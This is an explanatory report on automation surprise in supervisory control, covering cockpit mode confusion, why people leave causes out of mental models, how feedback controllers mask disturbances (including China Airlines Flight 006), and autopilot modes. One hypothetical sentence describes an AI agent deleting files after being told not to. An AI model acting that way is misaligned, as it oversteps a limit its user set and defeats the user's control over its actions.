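# Automation surprise and incomplete mental models in supervising multi-component systems, including AI agents

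## What is an automation surprise?

An automation surprise is an event in which automation does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something expected. The best-studied cases come from airliners. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes one from a NASA study. The researchers put 22 airline crews in simulators of two airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88, for realistic missions lasting two hours. Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set 5,000 in the autopilot's altitude window, which armed the autopilot to level off there, and made some ordinary adjustments to speed and rate of climb on the way up. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and he pressed the button that holds the current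 altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

The autopilot had worked as designed throughout. The captain was also wrong about the cause. The level-off had armed, but an automatic change in the autopilot, followed by one of his adjustments, had cancelled it during the climb.

### The supervisor, the model and the system

The captain's job in that climb was supervisory control, in which a machine does the moment-to-moment controlling and a person, the supervisor, sets its goals, watches it and may intervene. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) places this role between two easier ones. A driver working a manual gearbox in city traffic is "in the loop" and controls the machine directly. Someone asleep while a coffee maker follows its timer is "out of the loop" and need not care what the machine is doing. The supervisor is "on the loop" and has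 little to do until something goes wrong, but must then step in quickly. Barshi, a NASA researcher, imagines a person who has to supervise the coffee maker all night. The machine would have to show its current state, and the person would need to know the order of its states and what might keep it from moving on to the next one.

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model. It works towards a user's goal in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. The user is a supervisor in the same sense as the captain, although other people and companies control some of the components that shape what the agent does.

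A supervisor uses a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works, to predict and explain what the system does. According to *Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999), this model is based on the responses people learn to expect, through training and daily use, to their own inputs and to outside disturbances. Every mental model is incomplete. This is useful because, as Rushby and colleagues note, a model should leave out details that a person does not need to operate the system, but it causes problems when an omitted detail turns out to matter.

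Three terms help describe what a mental model leaves out. In this report, a force is anything that changes a system's behaviour, such as engine thrust, a number in an altitude window or a written instruction to an AI model. A component is a separable part of the system that contributes a force, and a controller is a person, organisation or device that can change what a component does. On the simulated flight, the engines and the autopilot were components. The captain was a controller of the autopilot because he could change its settings, and so was the manufacturer, because it had fixed the rules by which the autopilot responded to those settings.

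An omitted force is one that acts on the system but that the supervisor leaves out of their prediction. The automatic change during the climb was an omitted force for the captain.

### From remote manipulators to the airline cockpit

Supervisory control began as a way to operate machines from a distance. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) considered manipulators that would carry out complicated tasks on the Moon, on command from Earth. Because signals take time to travel that far and the operator cannot directly observe the work site, they proposed a computer-controlled remote unit that could make limited decisions of its own under supervision from home base. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) later surveyed the field for the US National Research Council in *Supervisory Control Systems*, and found supervisory control jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit, computer-aided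 manufacturing and the monitoring of hospital patients.

Airliners introduced in the early 1980s had much more cockpit automation than earlier ones, and NASA sent researchers to study how pilots adapted. *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology* (Curry, 1985) reports on just over 100 questionnaires from pilots new to the Boeing 767. Most of them enjoyed flying it more than older aircraft. They also reported what Curry listed as "points of confusion or surprise", chiefly the interaction between the autopilot and the autothrottle (the device that sets engine power), and an autopilot that turned the "wrong way" or failed to capture a course. One pilot wrote that "sometimes autothrottles reconnect when not expected to, even though they are working normally". As in this case, the main feature of an automation surprise is that a machine can surprise a qualified person even when it is working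 properly.

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. These pilots, too, were generally enthusiastic, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. The study became known for the questions pilots asked about the automation, all of which a person with an adequate mental model could answer: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

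Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, built a research programme on these complaints and studied how pilots worked with the flight management system, the computer at the core of cockpit automation. They treated pilots and machines as one joint cognitive system, so they looked for the causes of misunderstandings in both. The standard reference for the term "automation surprise" is a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), *Automation surprises*. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) cites that chapter in defining automation surprises as situations in which crews are surprised by what the automatic flight system does or does not do.

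Pilots still reported being surprised after the aircraft had become familiar. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put some of Wiener's statements to 757 and 767 pilots at another airline about a decade later. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the 562 usable replies averaged 3.37 for the statement that the automation still surprised them. This was only slightly lower than Wiener's result, although these pilots had far more hours on the type. Within the sample, pilots with more experience of automated aircraft agreed less. Only about a fifth of the pilots who received the survey returned it, so the average may not hold for all the fleet's pilots.

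### Three conditions that favour a surprise

Woods and Sarter drew together simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and accident investigations. They concluded that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions converge:

1. The automation acts on its own, without an immediately preceding command from the supervisor.
2. The supervisor's mental model has gaps about how the automation works in different situations.
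3. Feedback about what the automation is doing, and about what it will do next, is weak.

Each condition removes one way for the supervisor to keep track of the system. People who have just pressed a button watch for the result, but an uncommanded change gives them no such reason to look. A supervisor with a good enough model could still foresee the change, or, failing that, clear feedback could reveal it in time. When all three are missing, the supervisor's understanding no longer matches the system and nothing corrects it. Woods and Sarter present this as a pattern across several kinds of evidence but do not measure how much each condition contributes.

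The gaps are often specific to one part of a system. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which cockpit automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the events. As a group, the pilots understood one part of their equipment well and another badly, which a general measure of expertise would not have shown.

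Feedback can be weak even when the information is present. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data, meaning its presence somewhere in the cockpit, from its observability, which concerns the mental work a person needs to do to get meaning out of it. The small text labels that show the autopilot's current mode (the state that determines how it responds) are available to any pilot who looks, but their observability is poor. One pilot told the researchers that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it".

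This helps explain why, according to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover their misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft may pass the point where it should have begun its descent, or climb through the altitude where it should have levelled off. The delay matters for safety. The misunderstanding may have begun well before, and if a display had revealed it, the crew could have used that time to correct the problem. By the time the aircraft behaves oddly, the unwanted outcome is already under way, and the crew still has to work out what to do.

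In the simulator flight, the level-off was cancelled a little above 4,000 feet, and the mode display changed when it happened. The aircraft was climbing at 4,000 feet a minute, and the captain spoke only when it reached 5,000 feet, roughly twelve seconds later. At that rate, an aircraft climbs another 500 feet in seven and a half seconds.

De Boer and Dekker's survey of Dutch airline pilots, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, is consistent with this. Of the 176 pilots who explained how their most recent surprise came to light, 89% said they noticed it themselves, 7% said an alerting system warned them, and 5% said a fellow pilot pointed it out. Alarms were therefore rarely the first sign, but the survey doesn't distinguish pilots who noticed the surprise by watching the aircraft from those who noticed it by reading a display.

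Most such misunderstandings end harmlessly. Woods and Sarter say this is because skilled crews usually catch the problem and because serious trouble requires several unfavourable circumstances at once.

### How a force drops out of a prediction

"Gaps in the mental model" covers several situations. A supervisor may never have heard of a force, or may know it well and still predict as if it were not there. The classification below, which is this reference's own, has three ways of omitting a force that is acting and one reverse case, in which the supervisor counts on a force that is absent.

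| Case | The supervisor's position | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Has never learned that the force exists | A tenant sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and wakes in a cold flat, because a timer in the landlord's boiler room cuts the heating at eleven. |
| Known but not brought to mind | Could name the force if asked, but does not think of it when predicting | A couple programme the garden sprinkler for six on Saturday evenings and, months later, lay a table on the lawn for a Saturday dinner. |
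| Known but wrongly believed inactive | Thinks of the force and takes it to be off | An office worker back from holiday deletes the automatic reply on her phone. A second one on the mail server still tells colleagues that she is away. |
| Mirror case: counted on but absent | Predicts as if the force were acting | A man fills the coffee maker and sets the time, but never switches the timer on, and finds no coffee in the morning. |

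One event can contain more than one of these. The captain counted on a level-off that was no longer there, which is the mirror case, and he had left out the automatic change that removed it. Mistyped commands also fit. Woods and Sarter list erroneous inputs among the triggers of surprise, and a pilot who dials 15,000 instead of 5,000 is relying on a limit that does not exist.

An observer often can't tell which kind of omission took place. The captain may never have known that the autopilot could drop an armed level-off, or he may have learned it in training and not thought of it in a busy climb. Rushby and colleagues accept that a pilot could know about the automatic change but regard it as a mere detail of how the level-off works. Asking pilots to explain events, as Mauro and colleagues did, reveals forces they don't know about. It is less useful for finding forces they forget, since a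 pilot may explain an event correctly on paper and fail to think of it in the air. The distinction matters in practice because an explanation helps the tenant, but the couple with the sprinkler need a reminder on Saturday afternoon.

### Failures that need no omitted force

Automation catches people out for other reasons as well. A rough test is to imagine asking the supervisor, just before the event, what is acting on the system and what it will do next. The event has another explanation unless the answer is wrong because it leaves out something that is acting on the system or includes something that isn't.

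Inattention is one such reason. Curry concluded that flying any highly automated aircraft leaves room for distractions, and that monitoring suffers. A driver who looks up from a text message and is startled to find the car braking behind a lorry may know exactly how the system works. She would have predicted the braking if she had been watching the road.

Over-trust is harder to separate from automation surprise. De Boer and Dekker describe a model by Parasuraman and Manzey in which a long run of reliable operation makes people complacent, so they check less and lose track of the situation. An over-trusting supervisor can be aware of everything affecting the system and still overestimate how reliable one part is. De Boer and Dekker doubt that over-trust explains most surprises. Of 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 reported no change in their trust afterwards, and 38 named excessive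 trust or complacency among the causes. These are self-reports, and complacent pilots have trouble noticing their own complacency, so the figures weaken the over-trust explanation but do not rule it out.

A component failure is a fault in the equipment, and a supervisor who sees the warning light and understands it has no omission to correct in their mental model. If the failure is hidden, the supervisor may still count on a pump that has stopped. This error is the reverse of an omission, because the supervisor's mental model includes a working pump that the system no longer has.

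Finally, a supervisor can know that a force is present but expect it to have more effect than it does. Suppose a user tells an AI agent not to delete any files, and the agent receives the instruction but deletes some anyway. The user is surprised even though their mental model left nothing out, because they overestimated how strongly the instruction would bind the agent.

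## Why do people leave causes out of their mental models?

Some gaps in a mental model are unavoidable. Understanding a phenomenon completely would require knowing every variable and condition behind it (Heck, 2026, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*). Psychologists have studied which causes people leave out and whether they notice the omission.

### Merging states that differ

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before they act. Such a model is selective and does not have to look like the real thing. One of Craik's examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that works like the tides only in the respects that matter for predicting them.

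Neville Moray, who studied the operators of industrial plants, described this selection more exactly in a 1990 paper on the structure of mental models. He treated an operator's model as a homomorphism, a many-to-one mapping in which several distinct states of the plant become a single state in the model.

There is an exact test for whether such a merger is safe. The version here simplifies a definition that appears in Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Let s be the real state of the system, i an input such as a button press, and δ(s, i) the state that the system goes to next. Let h(s) be the state in the person's model that stands for s, and δ′ the rule by which the person predicts the next state. The model predicts correctly if, for every state and every input:

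h[δ(s, i)] = δ′[h(s), i]

The left side is what really happens, described in the model's terms. The right side is what the person predicts.

Suppose a woman opens her garage door with a one-button remote control. The garage has a holiday lock inside that, when switched on, makes the door ignore the remote. Her husband can switch the lock on only when the door is closed. Her mental model has two states, "open" and "closed", and doesn't include the lock.

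| Real state | Her model's state | She predicts that the button will | The button really |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, lock off | Closed or open: open | Close the door | Closes the door |
| Closed, lock off | Closed | Open the door | Opens the door |
| Closed, lock on | Closed | Open the door | Does nothing |

If the lock is on for two weeks a year, her model is right for the other fifty. Then she comes home early from a holiday, presses the button and nothing happens. To repair the model, she has to split "closed" into two states, locked and unlocked, because any single prediction for "closed" will be wrong for one of them.

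The door motor has a lamp, which her model also leaves out. Unlike the missing lock, the missing lamp can't make her prediction about the door wrong, because the button moves the door the same way whether the lamp is on or off.

### What people learn from using a device

Daily use teaches people only part of a system. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman watched experienced users think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on three kinds of hand-held calculator. He concluded that most people's understanding of the devices they use is meagre and full of gaps. They forget details, confuse similar machines and have very limited ability to run a model in their heads. They also do extra physical work to avoid mental work.

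Most of the people Norman observed had used several calculators and mixed up their features, so they pressed CLEAR on every machine before each problem, often several times. Only one of the three kinds of calculator needed this. Norman still considered the habit a sensible simplification, because a single rule worked on every calculator and saved people from remembering the differences.

The rule is safe between problems, when the calculator holds nothing worth keeping. Halfway through a problem, extra presses of the clear button could erase a stored result. One user who needed to clear the display then balked, unsure whether the button would also clear the stored numbers. The user hadn't needed to know this to follow the rule until that point.

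### Causes that people know but do not consider

People can also leave out a cause they know well. A theory of reasoning developed by Philip Johnson-Laird, who published *Mental Models* in 1983, helps explain why. In his account, people reason by picturing possibilities, and to save effort they picture only some in full and leave others implicit.

Suppose a garage door's manual says that if the lock is on, a warning light is red. There are then three possibilities: the lock is on and the light is red, the lock is off and the light is not red, or the lock is off and the light is red for another reason, such as a low battery. According to Johnson-Laird's theory, people tend to picture only the first in full. Someone who sees a red light may then conclude that the lock is on. They could have thought of the battery by going through the cases one by one, but nothing in their mental model prompted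 them to.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured a related effect. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, which engineers use to assess the risks of complex systems. The one in these experiments showed why a car might fail to start. Its seven branches were the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and "all other problems".

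*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same three researchers, gives the details. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, and two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

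The pruned causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown. The researchers calculated the expected increase from the answers of students who had seen the full tree. For example, they gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and a total of 39.0% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those three branches were missing, "all other problems" should have received 46.8%.

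| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | "All other problems" in the full tree | What it should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved about 6 percentage points to "all other problems" when they should have moved 39. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43%. A second study replicated this finding. People in it who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely, so an incomplete list of causes can make a system seem more reliable than a full list does.

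The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and must have known that cars have ignition systems. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but in their data the mechanics did a little better. They adjusted by about two-fifths of the amount they should have, against about a sixth for the students who saw the same pruned tree. The groups of mechanics were small (only 13 saw the full tree), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still failed to adjust completely.

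Forgetting may not account for the whole shortfall. A student who saw no ignition branch might have counted some electrical faults under "battery", and so sorted those causes differently rather than left them out. The shortfall was also measured against other people's estimates, not records of real breakdowns. Even so, the experiments are a reason not to assume that a supervisor who knows about a cause will take it into account. The causes listed on a display or checklist can affect which ones people think of, even when they know of others.

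### Why people do not notice the gaps

A supervisor who knew how incomplete their model was could be careful with it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University published studies suggesting that people are poor judges of this. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
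2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Across variations of this procedure, people reported less understanding after writing explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies have reported the illusion in experts and in children. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied 48 children in each of three school grades, starting with kindergarten.

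One proposed explanation is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Another is that people focus on a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones. Either habit could lead supervisors to take their fluency in operating a system as a sign that they know everything acting on it.

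Researchers disagree about why the ratings fall. The usual explanation, that people discover a particular gap when they get stuck describing a mechanism, is at best incomplete. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 online participants rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained, even though getting stuck on a zip can't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of an unrelated device.

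People may have generalised from one failure to their knowledge as a whole. They may also have rated themselves too highly at first, since such ratings often drop the second time even if nothing happens in between. To check this, Meyers and colleagues' next two experiments included groups who explained nothing. Explaining one thing again lowered people's reported knowledge of other things. Asking supervisors to explain a system might therefore make them more modest about their knowledge without showing them which cause they have missed.

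### Does good control require a complete model?

Conant and Ashby proved a much narrower theorem than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," suggests. The title seems to imply that a supervisor whose model has gaps is a bad regulator.

A regulator, in their sense, responds to what a system does in order to keep the outcome steady. Let S be the set of states the system can be in, R the regulator's possible actions and Z the possible outcomes. The state and the action together determine the outcome, and each state has a fixed probability. The best regulator is the one that gives the outcomes the lowest entropy:

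H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and rises as the probabilities spread more evenly over the outcomes.

The proof shows that the best possible regulator must get a single outcome from any given state. If a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B from the same state, it could produce the more common outcome a little more often and the rarer one a little less. This would make the probabilities more uneven and lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best possible.

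Several actions may lead to that outcome, but the regulator does just as well if it always uses the same one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes exactly one action in each state, so its actions are a mapping from S to R.

In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping, which can merge states freely. Suppose either frost or an open window can make a room cold, and turning up the heating restores 20 degrees in both cases. A regulator that turns up the heating whenever the room is cold can be optimal without distinguishing the two causes. "Optimal" here means only that the temperature has the lowest possible entropy, and a room that always stays at 5 degrees also has an entropy of zero.

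Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that the brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. If a model is something a person uses to predict and explain, this conclusion goes beyond their proof. A written list of states and responses would satisfy the theorem, even if the person following it didn't know why the responses worked. The theorem also concerns the best possible regulators, whereas a supervisor usually only needs to be good enough.

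Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. One centre in a cow's brain triggers heating after its blood cools, but its skin can sense cold air earlier, so its body can start heating before the blood cools. A supervisor who has left a force out of their mental model can respond only after that force has changed what the system does.

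### When a smaller model is enough

People have strong reasons to keep their mental models small. A system with ten influences that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible combinations. If only three influences matter for the task, a model of those three has eight combinations and predicts just as well. It is also easier to learn, remember and run in one's head.

People can also depend on others for details they lack. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people have skeletal frameworks of how things work, build richer theories when they need them, and rely on a division of cognitive labour. For example, a driver can leave fuel injection to a mechanic. Keil (2010) notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists' understanding may have similar gaps, and that science works anyway.

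Knowledge that someone else holds is useful only if you can get it in time. The woman's husband knows that the lock is on, but this doesn't help her while she is outside the garage and he is on a plane. Easy access to information may also keep people from noticing what they don't know. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they already know what they could get from a search engine or an AI system.

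Leaving a cause out of a mental model becomes harmful when the state of that cause requires a different action and the supervisor finds out too late to take it. Whether a different action is needed depends on the supervisor's goal. A supervisor who cares only about the temperature of a room can safely treat frost and an open window alike, but if the heating bill matters too, someone should close the window.

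How much delay is safe depends on the system. The woman outside her garage loses a few minutes, but a supervisor of a faster or more dangerous system may have only seconds. A long run of correct predictions offers little protection if the omitted cause stayed the same throughout. The woman's fifty weeks of correct predictions gave her no evidence about what the door would do with the lock on.

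## How does automatic control hide what is acting on a system?

An automatic control system can keep its supervisor from noticing even a force that acts continuously, because it cancels the effect that would have revealed the force.

### Compensation

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this for room temperature, and cruise control does it for a car's speed. A disturbance is anything else that pushes the quantity away from its target, such as cold weather or a hill, and compensation is the controller's action to counter it.

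A controller can compensate for a disturbance without detecting it. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes a candle placed near a thermostat. The thermostat stays at its set temperature because the heating runs less, and the rest of the room gets colder. This would puzzle anyone who didn't know about the thermostat. The thermostat would respond in the same way to a crowd of people or to warm weather, since it measures only its own temperature. Some controllers also compensate for a pilot's actions, as an autopilot did before the 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan, according to *Airbus 300B4-622R* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

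A controller of this kind therefore has no information about the cause of a disturbance to give a supervisor. At most, it could report how much correction it is applying.

### A worked example

Suppose a survey boat has to stay over one spot in a channel. A current pushes it sideways and an automatic thruster pushes it back. Let y be the boat's distance from the spot in metres, d the speed at which the current carries it, and u the speed that the thruster adds, both in metres per minute. The distance changes at the rate:

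y′ = d + u

For every metre of drift, the controller applies 10 metres per minute of thrust in the opposite direction, but the thruster can't exceed 10 either way:

u = −10y, limited to between −10 and 10

The current starts at zero and strengthens by 1 metre per minute every minute, so d = t after t minutes. Until the thruster reaches its limit, y′ = t − 10y. If the boat starts exactly on the spot, the solution is:

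y = t/10 − 1/100 + e^(−10t)/100

The last term falls almost to zero within the first minute. At minute 9, the boat is 0.89 metres from the spot and the thruster is pushing it back at 8.9 metres per minute. The current alone would carry the boat 9.5 metres in the next minute, but a supervisor watching the position display sees it move about 10 centimetres.

The thruster reaches its limit when y = 1, which happens at t = 10.1. Engineers call this saturation. From then on u stays at −10, so y′ = t − 10 and:

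y = 1 + [(t − 10)² − 0.01]/2

| Minute | Current (m/min) | Thruster (m/min) | Distance from the spot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −2.9 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 6 | −5.9 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 9 | −8.9 | 0.89 |
| 10.1 | 10.1 | −10 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 12 | −10 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 15 | −10 | 13.5 |

The current strengthens at the same pace throughout. The boat takes ten minutes to drift the first metre and less than five to drift another 12.5.

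Disconnecting the controller can cause trouble even before saturation. If the supervisor switches it off at minute 9 and does nothing else, u drops to zero and y′ = t. The distance is then 0.89 + (t² − 81)/2, which passes 10 metres at t = 9.96, about 58 seconds later. To hold the boat in place, the supervisor would have to supply 8.9 metres per minute of thrust immediately, but the position display does not show that figure.

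A more responsive controller hides the current better. If it applied 100 metres per minute of thrust for each metre of drift, with the same limit, the boat would be only 9 centimetres from the spot at minute 9.

### What watching the outcome can teach

Kennaway measured this effect in a simulation. A controller held a quantity steady against a disturbance that varied at random, but much more slowly than the controller could respond. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the disturbance had a correlation of 0.043 with the quantity, which Kennaway treats as indistinguishable from zero, and −0.999 with the controller's output. A record of the quantity alone would have shown almost no sign that the disturbance affected it, while a record of the controller's output would have shown the disturbance almost perfectly, with its sign reversed.

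The boat's controller is a simpler type that always leaves a small error. The boat's distance from the spot is about a tenth of the current's speed, so the two are closely correlated, and a supervisor with a perfect display could work out one from the other. In a real channel, waves might move the boat by more than 10 centimetres in either direction, and a drift of 10 centimetres a minute would be easy to miss. Sudden disturbances are easier to notice because they move the boat before the controller can respond.

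Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automatic control in industrial plants can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should "fail obviously". People often admire human operators because their performance declines gradually under difficulty, but gradual decline in a machine makes a failure harder to spot.

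An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time. They may also be out of practice, and the job is likely to require more skill than usual because something is wrong.

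### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. It was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorder and interviews.

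Light turbulence made the airspeed fluctuate, and the automatic system that managed the engines reduced thrust and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low thrust from about 10:11:10 and stopped burning fuel about a minute and a half later. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right.

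A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. The autopilot could not use the rudder and could only roll the aircraft left with surfaces on the wings, which also turned the pilots' control wheels. As the aircraft slowed, it needed increasingly more of this correction.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° left |
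| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left, autopilot disconnected | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the aircraft's bank angle hardly changed while the control wheel turned three times as far. After the automatic control reached its limit, the aircraft rolled to the right, slowly at first and then faster.

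The crew knew the engine had failed. They could also see the airspeed falling, which took up most of the captain's attention. The attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, gave little cause for alarm until the autopilot reached its limit. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. According to the NTSB, only the airspeed and the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. The captain's hands weren't on the wheel, and it wasn't among the instruments he regularly checked.

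The captain tried to lower the nose through the autopilot. The speed kept falling, so he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. By then the aircraft was banked 64 degrees, and disconnecting the autopilot removed the remaining correction to the left. Ten seconds later, the recorder showed the control wheel turned 59 degrees to the right, which would have made the roll worse. The aircraft entered cloud and rolled almost completely over, falling more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the investigators concluded that the pilots were disoriented. The captain regained control after coming out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. The aircraft had lost large parts of its tail, and two people were seriously injured.

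The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause, and found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The training manual told pilots to trim the rudder after an engine failure until the control wheel was roughly centred, and then to disconnect the autopilot. The captain had handled engine failures in the simulator, and the investigators thought he should have known that the autopilot couldn't use the rudder. He may therefore have known about the autopilot's growing correction but not thought of it at the time.

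### Poor feedback or too much automation?

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used this accident to argue that the real fault is that automation gives the people in charge too little feedback, and that people are wrong to blame "overautomation". He asks readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer flying by hand. The captain has delegated the flying in both cases, but the first officer would probably mention having to correct the aircraft more and more.

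A fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987 supports Norman. The autopilot was compensating for a growing difference in weight between the wings, and nobody noticed the control wheel turning. When the second officer pointed out an odd reading on a fuel gauge, the captain looked around the cockpit, saw the turned wheel, and had the autopilot disconnected to check. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed the imbalance. The second officer's remark was enough to reveal the problem, even though the automation was the same before and after it.

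Norman's other case is a commuter aircraft that crashed in Massachusetts in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer hadn't realised, partly because this captain rarely answered him anyway. Norman uses the crash to show that poor feedback can cause an accident without automation. But it also weakens his thought experiment, since a human pilot can be as silent as an autopilot.

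Norman's explanation fits the period before saturation in Flight 006 well. He accepts that the wheel's position was technically available to the crew, but thinks it was too easy to overlook. In an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the second officer missed the wheel's position again, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

Poor feedback is a weaker explanation for what happened after saturation. Norman writes that the crew then had too little time to find the cause and act, but 67 seconds passed between saturation and disconnection. For most of that time, the attitude indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator, showed a growing bank to the right, which the captain did not notice until he disconnected the autopilot. Crews can miss slow rolls even when no compensation has hidden them first. After later 747 upsets in which investigators suspected the autopilot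 itself, the NTSB warned that crews on long cruises might become less vigilant and react too late.

The NTSB thought that the captain would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to correct for it himself. If so, less automation would have given him more feedback, so the two explanations overlap. They differ on whether a supervisor who has good information but leaves the flying to the machine would do as well as a pilot flying by hand. Flight 006 can't settle this, because the captain neither had good information nor was flying by hand.

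When Norman later described his argument, he gave more weight to the amount of automation. Writing about automated cars, he said he had argued that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. Adding information to a display does little to help a supervisor who has stopped looking at it.

More feedback also gives supervisors more to monitor. Bainbridge cites research showing that people can't watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, so they need alarms for rare events. But Bainbridge warns that too many flashing lights confuse people, and describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

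On the boat, an earlier warning means more unnecessary alarms. An alarm that sounds when the thruster reaches half its limit would give the supervisor five minutes' warning of saturation. It would also sound in a current just over 5 metres per minute, which the thruster can easily handle. An alarm set at nine-tenths of the limit would sound less often but give only one minute's warning. An aircraft or a factory has many such controllers, and their alarms would compete for the same person's attention.

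Norman accepts much of this objection. He criticises simple alarms and compares badly designed feedback to a nagging "back-seat driver". He thinks any competent programmer could write a program to detect one known kind of compensation, such as a steadily turning control wheel. But in 1989 nobody knew how to build automation that could recognise an unfamiliar problem and mention it as naturally as a good first officer would.

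## How do automatic mode changes mislead a supervisor?

Automation can change how it responds to commands. A supervisor who misses the change may give an ordinary command and get an unexpected result.

### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state that determines how the automation responds to a given input or situation. Machines with more functions than buttons usually need modes. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a remote control that operates a television, a VCR, a stereo and a cable box. A viewer presses "VCR" and then "play" to start a film. When the phone rings, the viewer presses "mute" and nothing happens, because the remote is still in VCR mode and muting is a television command.

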